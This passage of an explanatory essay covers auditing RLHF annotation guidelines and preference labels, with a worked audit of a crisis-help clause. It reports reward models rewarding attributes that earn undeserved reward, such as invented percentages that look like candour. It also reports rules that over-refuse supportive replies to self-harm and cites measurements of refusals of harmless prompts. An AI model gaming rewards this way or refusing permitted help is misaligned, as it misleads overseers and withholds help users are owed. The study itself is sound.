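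The researchers also inferred a separate list of principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 and 12 labels. Each list helped predict its own user's choices but not the other's. The researchers had no separate test data for these lists, so the result is only suggestive. With more labels, an auditor could do the same for individual raters, or for batches of labels made under different versions of a guideline.

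### Starting with the differences between responses

A language model asked to explain each choice may give the explanations it tends to generate anyway. *What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses the labels only in the last of its three steps.

First, they convert each response into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to describe these differences with 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the responses. A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard the description if the results don't correlate with the feature. Finally, they use logistic regression to estimate how much each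 feature changes a response's chance of winning, after accounting for length.

They applied the method to seven datasets. The table gives some of the more telling results.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
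| PRISM | Won't express a personal opinion on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 | 23% |
| LMArena (Chatbot Arena's later name) | Refuses the user's request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |

In the LMArena comparisons where one response most clearly refused, the refusal was usually a correct response to a toxic request, and users usually preferred the unsafe alternative. A company that adds these votes to its own raters' labels also adds a preference for unsafe answers over refusals, which may contradict its guideline. Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the LMArena data, and it scored 8.9% on safety questions where guessing would score 25%. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons with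 the clearest refusals, it scored 46.2%, with no significant drop on other subjects.

Annotators in Community Alignment may have disfavoured responses that mentioned sustainability because they were following a sensible rule about staying on topic. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the prompt. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, since three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained on these labels could still learn to penalise sustainability where it is relevant.

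The features an auditor can recover also depend on the responses annotators saw. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM took its responses from 21 models, and the responses often differed in whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment prompted a single model for four responses with diverse values, so the responses differed more in content. An auditor could check a clause on refusals against the PRISM labels, but would learn little about it from Community Alignment.

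Movva and colleagues compared their method with that of Findeis and colleagues on five datasets, taking the top ten features from each method per dataset. Of the 50 features from each method, 43 from the newer one significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from the older one. The older method found broader principles and missed the preference for unsafe answers on LMArena. But the new features captured only about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers also removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is right. The method therefore mostly can't check whether labels follow a clause on factual accuracy.

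Some evidence suggests that the features match raters' reasons. Annotators explained some of their choices in Community Alignment, and 60.4% of the explanations matched at least one active feature, compared with 33.3% for randomly chosen inactive features. Such explanations are limited evidence, though, because people can give reasons for choices they did not make (choice blindness).

### The subject of a conversation is not a preference

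In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) drew up seven categories of human values from the philosophical literature, and five researchers applied them to 6,501 items from HH-RLHF. On 200 items that all five labelled, they agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85). The researchers then trained a classifier to label the whole of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. In a check of 500 of its labels, 84% were correct.

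Among the hand-labelled items, 37% concerned practical information and 31% knowledge, but only 3% concerned justice or human and animal rights. Obi and colleagues conclude that civic and social values are underrepresented. Such counts help a company check coverage, since it can't expect a reward model to learn a clause on rights from a handful of examples.

But it doesn't show what raters preferred. The classifier assigned knowledge to 33.84% of the chosen items and 33.71% of the rejected ones, and justice and rights to 1.76% of both. These percentages are similar partly because the two items in a comparison contain the same conversation up to the last reply. The classifier also read at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words), so in longer conversations it may not have reached the reply that differed. An auditor trying to recover a rule has to classify the difference between two responses,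 as Movva and colleagues did.

### Measuring what a reward model rewards

A company can also ask which features earn a high score from the reward model. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo check each response in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were intended (helpfulness and harmlessness), and the other 17 were potential distractions, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They then fitted

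$$r(t_i) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t_i(\tau) + \varepsilon_i$$

where $r(t_i)$ is the score of a conversation with its response, $t_i(\tau)$ is 1 if feature $\tau$ is present and 0 if not, $\alpha_i$ absorbs the effect of the shared prompt, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining error. The weight $\beta_\tau$ is the number of points the feature adds when the other features stay the same.

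Revel and colleagues measured these weights in two public reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. The first was trained on three datasets, and the second on the same three plus HH-RLHF. The weight of harmlessness was −0.85 in the first model and 2.09 in the second. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a harmless response would beat an otherwise equal harmful one 30% of the time in the first model and 89% in the second.

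Adding labels from Anthropic's raters reduced the weight of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. An auditor who examined only the finished model would have found that it rewards eloquence and might have blamed those raters. The earlier model is therefore as important to the audit as the finished one.

The second model still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of comparisons. GPT-4 Turbo rated the two responses equally helpful and harmless in 73% of all pairs. In the other 27%, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs that both reward models ranked as the raters did, but on only 34% of those that both ranked the other way. Raters may have mislabelled many of the latter, or the models may share a bias that the raters don't. Revel and colleagues warn of this circularity in using language models to assess one another.

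A regression can also attribute to one feature the effect of another that tends to accompany it. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a language model to rewrite a response, aiming to change only one attribute, and measures how the score changes. However, the rewrite usually changes other things too.

In one test, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When they asked GPT-4o to make it begin with a consonant, GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that an initial vowel lowers the score by two points. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the new version to begin with a vowel again, and it still scored −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct effect, zero.

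For a response $y$ that has the attribute, let $y'$ be the rewrite without it and $y''$ the second rewrite, which restores it. The estimated effect is

$$\delta = R(x, y'') - R(x, y')$$

where $R$ is the reward for a response to prompt $x$. For responses that start without the attribute, the two terms change places, and the researchers average over many responses. The method is correct if the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and if they add to the score independently of the attribute.

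For several leading reward models, simple averages gave much larger effects for length than the double rewrites did. Reber and colleagues suggest that faulty measurement may explain much of the reported bias towards long responses. For a humility instruction, however, even two rewrites may not be enough. Adding a hedge usually lengthens an answer and removing one shortens it, so the accidental change in length depends on the direction of the rewrite. An auditor would have to keep the length fixed in both rewrites.

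The more recent *RewardExplainer* (2026) also searches for the attributes automatically, and identifies six that can earn undeserved reward, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. The researchers used GPT-4o to add one of these attributes to the losing response in a comparison without changing its substance, and trained reward models on the result. All three models they tested improved on two benchmarks for such biases and largely kept their general ability. A company that rewards humility should check for quantified uncertainty in particular, because an invented percentage can look like candour.

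### Nearly identical prompts

A reward model may reward mostly the right features and still miss a detail that changes which response is right. *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test for this called Contrast Instructions, which pairs similar prompts that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. A program finds these pairs by selecting prompts whose embeddings have a cosine similarity between 0.75 and 0.9, where 1 is the maximum.

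| Test | Reward models | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given a prompt, score its own answer above the other prompt's answer | 53.6% | 82.8% | 50% |
| Given an answer, score it higher with its own prompt than with the other | 49.4% | 81.7% | 50% |

The reward models were early ones with 7 billion parameters, so current models may do far better. But the early models chose the preferred response 75.6% of the time on ordinary test data, and that result did not reveal the problem.

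The second row is weaker evidence of a problem than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt. Adding ten points to the score of every response about ROM would leave all the formula's predictions unchanged, so ordinary training doesn't teach a model to make scores comparable across prompts.

Shen and colleagues also trained one reward model on examples of this kind and used it to train a policy. Human judges compared this policy's answers to 500 questions with those of a policy trained with an ordinary reward model. They preferred the first policy's answers 42.2% of the time and the second's 31.1% of the time, and were unsure about the rest.

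A company could write similar pairs for each clause of its guideline. Suppose raters should favour a direct answer when a user asks about an adult's dose of ibuprofen, but a referral to a doctor when the user asks about a newborn's. If the reward model scores the direct answer higher in both cases, it hasn't learned the distinction. The company would then need to check the labels to see whether raters had applied it.

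### A proposal: variation detection for preference pairs

Dickinson and Meurers found errors in treebanks by searching for strings of words that recur with different tags. A company could look for contradictions in preference data in a similar way, though the procedure proposed below is not an established method.

1. Find two comparisons with nearly identical prompts, in which each response in one closely matches a response in the other.
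2. Mark the match as a contradiction if the raters preferred opposite responses.
3. Have a reviewer or an AI grader name the guideline clause that should decide each match, and put matches that no clause covers in a separate group.
4. Compare the rate of contradictions between groups, then read the contradictions together with the rater, the date and the guideline version.

High similarity between two prompts isn't enough for a match, because a question about RAM can look very similar to one about ROM. People would have to check that no difference between the prompts justifies opposite labels. Close matches may also be rare, but a company can create exact ones by sending some comparisons out for labeling twice.

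If a share $q$ of labels follows one rule and the rest follow the opposite rule, two independent labels contradict each other with probability $2q(1-q)$, which is at most 50%. The hypothetical example below has 50 matches for each of four clauses. Raters split 70 to 30 between two versions of the dose rule and 60 to 40 between two readings of "direct", and they miss fabricated links 10% of the time.

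| Clause | Contradictions | What the contradictions have in common | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | 21 (42%) | One label dates from before the April revision and the other from after it | Mixed versions |
| "Direct" advice | 24 (48%) | The two labels come from different raters, each of whom is consistent | Ambiguity |
| Invented web links | 9 (18%) | No pattern by rater or date | Rater mistakes |
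| More citations | 0 | – | None visible |

With 50 matches, the first two rates have a margin of error of about 14 points, so the company can't tell which clause causes more contradictions. It has to read the cases to identify the likely causes. Like the treebank method, this one misses a wrong rule that every rater follows, such as the citation rule. Inferring principles from the labels could reveal that rule, because "prefer the response with more citations" would predict the labels well.

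### Guideline, raters or explaining model?

A mismatch between guidelines and labels can be hard to interpret, as Anthropic's 2022 labels show. In its instructions to crowdworkers, Anthropic praised a rough estimate of an air fare that was presented as rough. Yet Movva and colleagues found that annotators in HH-RLHF were less likely to prefer responses that express uncertainty or deflect.

The guideline could be responsible, because Anthropic mostly left "helpful" undefined and many crowdworkers may have taken it to mean giving a definite answer. Or the crowdworkers may have ignored the instruction, as they often did with the warning about web links. Or they may have followed it, and GPT-5's description of the feature may be misleading because it groups honest uncertainty with deflection.

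Suppose 100 responses express uncertainty. Fifty are honest estimates and win 60% of their comparisons, as the guideline intends. The other 50 are confused or evasive and win 10%. Together they win 35% of their comparisons, so the recovered rule is to avoid expressing uncertainty, even though raters usually preferred the honest estimates.

An auditor should first rule out this kind of error by having people sort a sample of the responses without seeing the model's description. The auditor can also test the method by relabeling a copy of the data using a known rule and checking that the method recovers it. If the labels are randomly shuffled instead, the method should find nothing that predicts new comparisons.

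Good predictions don't prove that raters used the recovered principles. GPT-4o predicted AlpacaEval's original labels about as well without any principles as with them, because its own preferences already resembled the raters'. Findeis and colleagues also note that several lists of principles may explain the same labels equally well. A model can also fail to apply principles that conflict with its own preferences. GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance on the reversed labels, even with the principles that had worked for GPT-4o.

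If the mismatch remains after these checks, the auditor still has to separate the guideline's effect from the raters'. Careful reviewers can judge the same comparisons using only the guideline text that was in force at the time. The company can also randomly give new raters either the old clause or a reworded one.

| Check | Guideline caused the mismatch | Raters departed from the guideline | Explaining model was wrong |
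|---|---|---|---|
| People sort the responses by hand | Mismatch remains | Mismatch remains | Mismatch shrinks or disappears |
| Careful reviewers apply the old text | They choose as the raters did, or disagree with each other | They follow the intended rule and the raters don't | They and the raters both follow the intended rule |
| New raters receive a reworded clause | Their labels change | Their labels change little | Their labels already follow the rule |

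These outcomes can overlap. A reworded clause may work because it is clearer, or only because raters notice it more. Raters may also understand a rule but lack the means to follow it. If they prefer responses with broken links because checking every link takes too long, a link-checking tool should change their labels, but rewording the rule won't.

A company that uses an AI grader can test directly for influences that the guideline doesn't mention. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model proposes concepts that might affect another model's decisions, then writes two versions of each input, one with the concept and one without. If the decisions differ significantly between the versions and the tested model doesn't cite the concept as a reason, the researchers count the concept as a hidden bias. For a grader of chatbot responses, the concept might be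 a confident tone. If adding a confident tone changes the verdict but the grader's explanation cites only the clause on accuracy, rewriting that clause may not fix the problem.

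## A complete guideline audit, worked through

The following audit combines several checks because no single check finds every kind of fault in a guideline. The audit is a proposal rather than an established procedure, and the figures in the worked example are invented.

1. State whose judgement the labels should record.
2. Number every clause of the guideline.
3. Sample comparisons clause by clause.
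4. Have two people label each comparison independently.
5. Have a third person assign a cause to each disagreement.
6. Revise the text and label again.
7. Compare reward models trained on labels from the old and new texts.
8. Check the policy.
9. Log the change.

The example follows one rule in an annotation guideline, "prefer the response that gives the user concrete help in a crisis". Raters have labelled 100,000 comparisons under this guideline, about 2,000 of which involve a crisis.

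### Whose judgement, and which clause

The company wants raters to apply its policy, so according to Coyne it should choose raters who are likely to judge as its designers would, ask them which response "best fits company policy", and test them against reference labels. But a chatbot's designers may not know what helps a person in a crisis. Coyne mainly recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and deciding the raters' role in each. Here the company could itself decide that help in a crisis matters more than brevity, and hire crisis counsellors to judge which responses would help. The counsellors would work without the guideline, and their choices would become the reference labels.

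The company then numbers its rules, and the crisis rule becomes clause 14. Numbered clauses are easier to check against each other, and a program can do part of the work. In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) wrote eight rules, each an exact logical condition, for judging responses. A language model records ten facts about each prompt and response, such as the topic, whether the user wants a method, and whether the response is a refusal. The rules convert these facts into one of five verdicts, and the response with the better verdict wins the comparison. The researchers used a solver, a program that tests logical conditions, to confirm that rules with different verdicts can never apply to the same facts. They also listed every combination of facts that no rule covers.

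One of their rules, which resembles clause 14, generally counts a refusal on self-harm as justified if the response directs the user to help. Suppose a user mentions thoughts of self-harm without asking for a method and without any educational, historical or fictional framing. A refusal with a crisis line gets the second-best verdict. A supportive reply with useful information matches none of the eight rules, so the comparison drops out of the training data. If the user asks how to get through the night, and the language model records this as a request for a method, the supportive reply gets the worst verdict, "harmful compliance". The solver can't detect this problem, because the rules don't contradict each other. Lyu and Rahmani acknowledge that their record of useful information doesn't distinguish harmful instructions from safe help, so people still have to read the cases.

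### Why the sample goes by clause

Suppose clause 14 has a fault that affects a quarter of crisis comparisons, or 0.5% of the whole dataset. If a fault affects a share $q$ of comparisons, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains at least one affected comparison is $1-(1-q)^n$. For a 95% chance, the company needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.995} \approx 598$$

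Even then, a reviewer has to recognise the fault from a single case. If reviewers recognise it only 30% of the time, the company needs about 2,000 comparisons. Among the crisis comparisons, where $q$ is 0.25, a sample of 11 has a 95% chance of including the fault at least once, and a sample of 200 should include it about 50 times.

An AI grader can sort the comparisons by clause, and people can check some of its choices. The company should also sample comparisons that match no clause, which reveal gaps in the guidelines, and comparisons that never received a label. Lyu and Rahmani's language model failed to produce a usable record for 8 of 200 prompts. All 8 were self-harm prompts marked as harmful, and an audit of finished labels would have missed them.

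### Two labels and a cause

Two reviewers independently label 200 crisis comparisons, using the text that raters had at the time. They disagree on 48. A third person, the adjudicator, reads the clause and the two responses before seeing the labels, decides which response the text supports, and then records a cause.

| Cause | Cases | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's slip | 10 | A reviewer overlooked a phone number at the end of a response |
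| Ambiguity: "crisis" | 12 | The user has lost a job, and only one reviewer counted this as a crisis |
| Ambiguity: "concrete help" | 11 | One response lists steps, and the other offers to write a message to a friend |
| Gap: location | 6 | The user lives in Kenya, and one response gives an American number |
| Conflict with clause 9, "avoid medical advice" | 5 | One response explains what to do after an overdose |
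| Neither response is better | 4 | The responses differ only in wording |

The guideline is at fault in 34 of the 48 cases, so retraining raters would leave most of the disagreement in place. Assigning fault is a judgement, so a second adjudicator should code some of the cases without seeing the first adjudicator's codes.

Unlike ordinary quality control, this audit records the causes of labelling problems. *OSReward* (2026), a test of reward models for agents that operate computers, had three annotators label every recording of an agent at work. When they disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the recording together and made the final decision. This gives a careful label but doesn't establish whether the instructions caused the disagreement. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a project on privacy for AI agents, used a language model to check raters' written explanations against their labels. Researchers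 then reviewed raters with poor explanations by hand and removed some of those raters. This can catch carelessness, but a rater who reads "crisis" too broadly may explain every label clearly and pass the review.

Disagreements can't reveal a wrong rule that both reviewers followed, so a counsellor also labels 50 of the 152 comparisons on which they agreed. The counsellor chooses differently in 9, and the company, after reading them, sides with the counsellor in 7. In all 7, clause 14 favoured a list of practical steps over a response that first asked whether the user was safe. At the same rate, the full 152 would include about 21 such cases. Adding the 34 disagreements brings the total to roughly 55 of the 200 comparisons in which clause 14 is at fault.

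### Revising the clause and testing the new wording

The company replaces the sentence with four shorter rules:

- **14a.** A crisis is a situation in which somebody may come to serious harm within days.
- **14b.** If the user may be in danger now, prefer the response that checks on their safety before giving other advice.
- **14c.** Otherwise, prefer the response with a step the user can take where they live.
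- **14d.** First aid and directions to emergency services don't count as medical advice under clause 9.

Two new reviewers then label 200 different crisis comparisons. They need to be new because the original pair may remember rulings that aren't in the text. Revising instructions in this way can raise agreement. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that handle images, researchers refined their instructions over several pilots, and the rate at which all three annotators agreed on whether an answer was correct rose from 61% to 75%. For clause 14, however, the company should give more weight to the adjudicator's causes and the counsellor's labels than to agreement.

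Careful reviewers may also respond to a text differently from ordinary raters, so the company runs a wording experiment with its usual workforce. It uses comparisons in which only one response checks on the user's safety. Suppose raters choose that response 50% of the time under the old text, and the company wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Each version then needs

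$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4\big]}{(0.6-0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

independent labels. A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so 390 is a reasonable target. Labels from the same rater aren't independent, though. If their correlation is 0.05 and each rater labels $m$ comparisons, the company has to multiply 390 by $1+0.05(m-1)$.

| Comparisons per rater | Labels needed per version | Raters needed per version |
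|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | 390 |
| 20 | 760 | 38 |
| 100 | 2,320 | 24 |

Raters who share an employer may also judge alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that if 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and each gives one label, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels within a group, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation. The company can avoid much of the problem by randomly assigning both versions of the guidelines within every vendor's team. If one vendor used the old text and another the new, a difference between the vendors would look like an effect of the wording.

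### From new labels to a new policy

The company now relabels all 2,000 crisis comparisons under the new text and trains two reward models, one with the old crisis labels and one with the new. The other 98,000 labels are the same for both. It tests the models on 200 new crisis pairs with reference labels from counsellors. The old-text model chooses the counsellors' response in 116 pairs (58%) and the new-text model in 142 (71%). Only the new-text model is right in 40 pairs, and only the old-text model is right in 14, so the 13-point gain has a margin of error of about 7 points. The company should also train each model several times and check that the new-text model has not become worse on other subjects.

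He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made the closest published comparison in *AIR*. They had a language model judge responses to the same prompts under six sets of instructions, then trained a policy directly on each set of labels and averaged each policy's scores on several benchmarks.

| Instructions to the grader | Average score of the policy |
|---|---|
| Score one response at a time, no guideline | 43.45 |
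| Compare two responses, no guideline | 41.47 |
| Compare, with an explanation | 41.75 |
| Compare, with a general guideline | 41.30 |
| Compare, with a general guideline and an explanation | 41.23 |
| Compare, with a detailed guideline and an explanation | 40.33 |

The policy scored 34.03 before this training, so having labels mattered far more than the instructions did. The detailed guideline produced the weakest of the six policies, but a language model had written that guideline, and the benchmarks tested abilities such as maths, coding and general chat. A clause on crises could work as intended without raising any of these scores, so the company needs its own crisis prompts.

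Lyu and Rahmani show that a small dataset can be enough to compare two label sets. They trained policies on 465 pairs, five times for each of two labelling methods. The language model labelling the pairs either interpreted each prompt once and applied that interpretation to every response, or interpreted the prompt afresh with each response. The shared interpretation reduced refusals of harmless prompts by about 3 percentage points, with no detectable change in refusals of toxic ones. Both methods used the same rules, so the result concerns how the model interpreted the prompts, not how the rules were worded.

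The company can use the labels for clause 14 to predict how much the policy should change. When raters choose the reply that checks on safety 60% of the time instead of 50%, the reward for checking on safety increases by $\ln(60/40)$, or about 0.4 points. If the starting model checks on safety in 20% of its replies to crisis prompts, training at tilt strength 2 should raise that share to 36%. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a rise, the company would need about 120 crisis prompts for each policy.

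It should also look for side effects, for which Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose useful measures. They count the sentences that validate the user's feelings, $V$, and those that redirect the user towards resources or solutions, $R$, and calculate $(V+1)/(R+1)$. A reply with three validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 2, while a bare list of three steps scores 0.25. A very high score may mean that the policy has learned to comfort people without helping them, and a very low score may mean that it goes straight to instructions. Their test set also includes neutral questions, which would show whether the policy has begun asking users if they are safe in response to ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe. They have not yet established how reliable these measures are.

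### What to write in the log

The log entry for clause 14 should contain the old and new texts, the date each group of raters received the change, the adjudicator's counts, the test results, the labels the company replaced, and the name of the person who approved the revision. If each label also has a version tag, a later auditor can work out which text produced it. Because Lyu and Rahmani's rules are formal and their records contain the facts, rules and ranking behind every label, they can change a rule and recompute the labels without running the language model again. A recomputed label will still be wrong if the model misread the prompt.

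Existing documentation standards cover part of this. *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) gives dataset creators questions on motivation, composition, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. *Whose Ground Truth?* (2021) cites another standard from 2018, the data statements that Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed to reduce bias in language technology. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) comes closest to what a guideline audit needs. Its questions cover the exact instructions annotators received, how the creators chose the wording and checked that it was clear, and whether they analysed the sources of disagreement. But these standards describe a whole dataset, and its labels may have come from dozens of versions of a guideline. The company therefore also needs a log entry for each change to the guideline.

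### Who should carry it out

The developer has the labels, the old texts and the authority to decide what a clause should achieve. It also has reasons to find little wrong, especially if the people who wrote the guideline also audit it. At a minimum, the adjudicator should come from another team.

Raters are often the first to run into a fault in the guidelines, but they may have little reason to report it. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had work rejected or went unpaid, often because of unclear instructions. On some platforms, clients can block workers who offer feedback. When a rule is ambiguous, workers may also assume that the client knows best and guess what it wants. If their guesses agree, the labels look consistent and an auditor would not learn that the raters were guessing. A company can counter this by paying raters for the time they spend reporting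 problems and not penalising labels they flag as uncertain.

Outside auditors have less reason to protect the guideline, but without access to the raters' instructions they can check only the published policy. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the behavioural guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published. Using 2,360 prompts and AI judges, it found significant and consistent discrepancies between the models' behaviour and what developers had promised, but it could not trace a discrepancy to a clause in the raters' instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes public commitments about training intent that go beyond directly measurable behaviour, so testing the model alone cannot verify them.

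A sensible division of work would have raters report problems, the developer run the audit, and an outsider choose some of the clauses and repeat a random sample of the adjudications. The outsider would need the dated guidelines and the individual labels, but not necessarily the model's weights.

### What developers disclose

Developers publish much more about how their models should behave than about what they tell raters. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information. On average, the companies disclosed 67% of the items on model behaviour policy but only 31% of those on how they acquired training data, which include the instructions for producing it. Anthropic scored 100% and 25% respectively, and OpenAI 75% and 8%. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI no point for the instructions and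 lists them as "Not disclosed". The standard wasn't especially strict, since a developer that uses a vendor could earn the point by publishing what it told the vendor, even if raters saw a different text. IBM scored on every item about training resources, so companies that withhold this information are at least partly choosing to.

A published model specification is only a partial substitute for the raters' guideline. RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reports that OpenAI intended its first Model Spec to guide researchers and data labellers. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) says that the public version may not include every detail and that production models don't yet fully reflect it. So an outsider who finds a mismatch between the specification and a model's behaviour can't tell whether it comes from an unpublished detail, the raters' guideline,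 the labels or the training.

The law doesn't fill this gap either. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for these developers apply from August 2026. But the summary can describe where labels came from without including the instructions given to raters. The accompanying code of practice covers more documentation, but signatories are only "encouraged to consider" making it public. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but not to publish guidelines for raters.

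### Gaming, cost and length

Companies can object that publishing a guideline helps people game it. This is a serious concern for some clauses, such as a rule that specifies exactly which chemistry questions a model should answer, because people can phrase a dangerous request to fit. It is much less serious for clause 14, because someone who learns the rule and pretends to be in danger gets a question about their safety. A company could publish the log and most clauses, and keep the sensitive clauses and reference labels private. The objection doesn't apply to an outside auditor who reads the text in confidence. Contracts may be a more practical obstacle. Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that data vendors' default terms often prohibit customers from releasing what they buy.

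The time an audit takes depends on how many clauses are audited in full. Suppose it takes 5 minutes to label an item, 15 minutes to adjudicate a disagreement and 3 minutes to check one reply from the policy.

| Work on clause 14 | Hours |
|---|---|
| Double labelling of 200 comparisons | 33 |
| Adjudication of 48 disagreements | 12 |
| Counsellor's labels on 50 agreed cases | 4 |
| Double labelling under the new text | 33 |
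| Wording experiment, 760 labels per version | 127 |
| Relabelling the 1,240 crisis comparisons not yet labelled under the new text in the experiment | 103 |
| Reference labels for 200 test pairs | 17 |
| Human check of 400 replies from the policies | 20 |
| Total | about 350 |

At $50 an hour, this comes to about $17,500, not counting computing. Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, so one full audit would add 3.5%. Auditing 100 clauses this way would cost $1.75 million, more than three times the price of that contract. But the company could begin with 30 comparisons per clause, which gives a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects a tenth of comparisons. With double labelling, adjudication and ten reference labels, this takes about 8 hours per clause, or 800 hours for all 100. *OSReward* needed roughly 800 human hours for its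 labelling and review, so this workload is realistic. The company can then save the full audit for clauses where the first check finds a problem or where a mistake could cause serious harm.

The objection that raters don't read long guidelines is harder to answer. The audit replaced one sentence in clause 14 with four rules, and doing the same throughout a 170-page guideline could make it unusable. The weak result for the detailed guideline in *AIR* suggests that extra text may not help an AI grader either, even though the grader has all of it in its prompt. The company can use the wording experiment to check whether raters read the new text, as long as they work at their normal speed and nobody tells them which clause has changed. If the new text doesn't change their labels, they may not have read it. The company could then show clause 14 on screen only when a prompt involves a possible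 crisis, and delete clauses that rarely decide a comparison unless they cover rare but serious cases.
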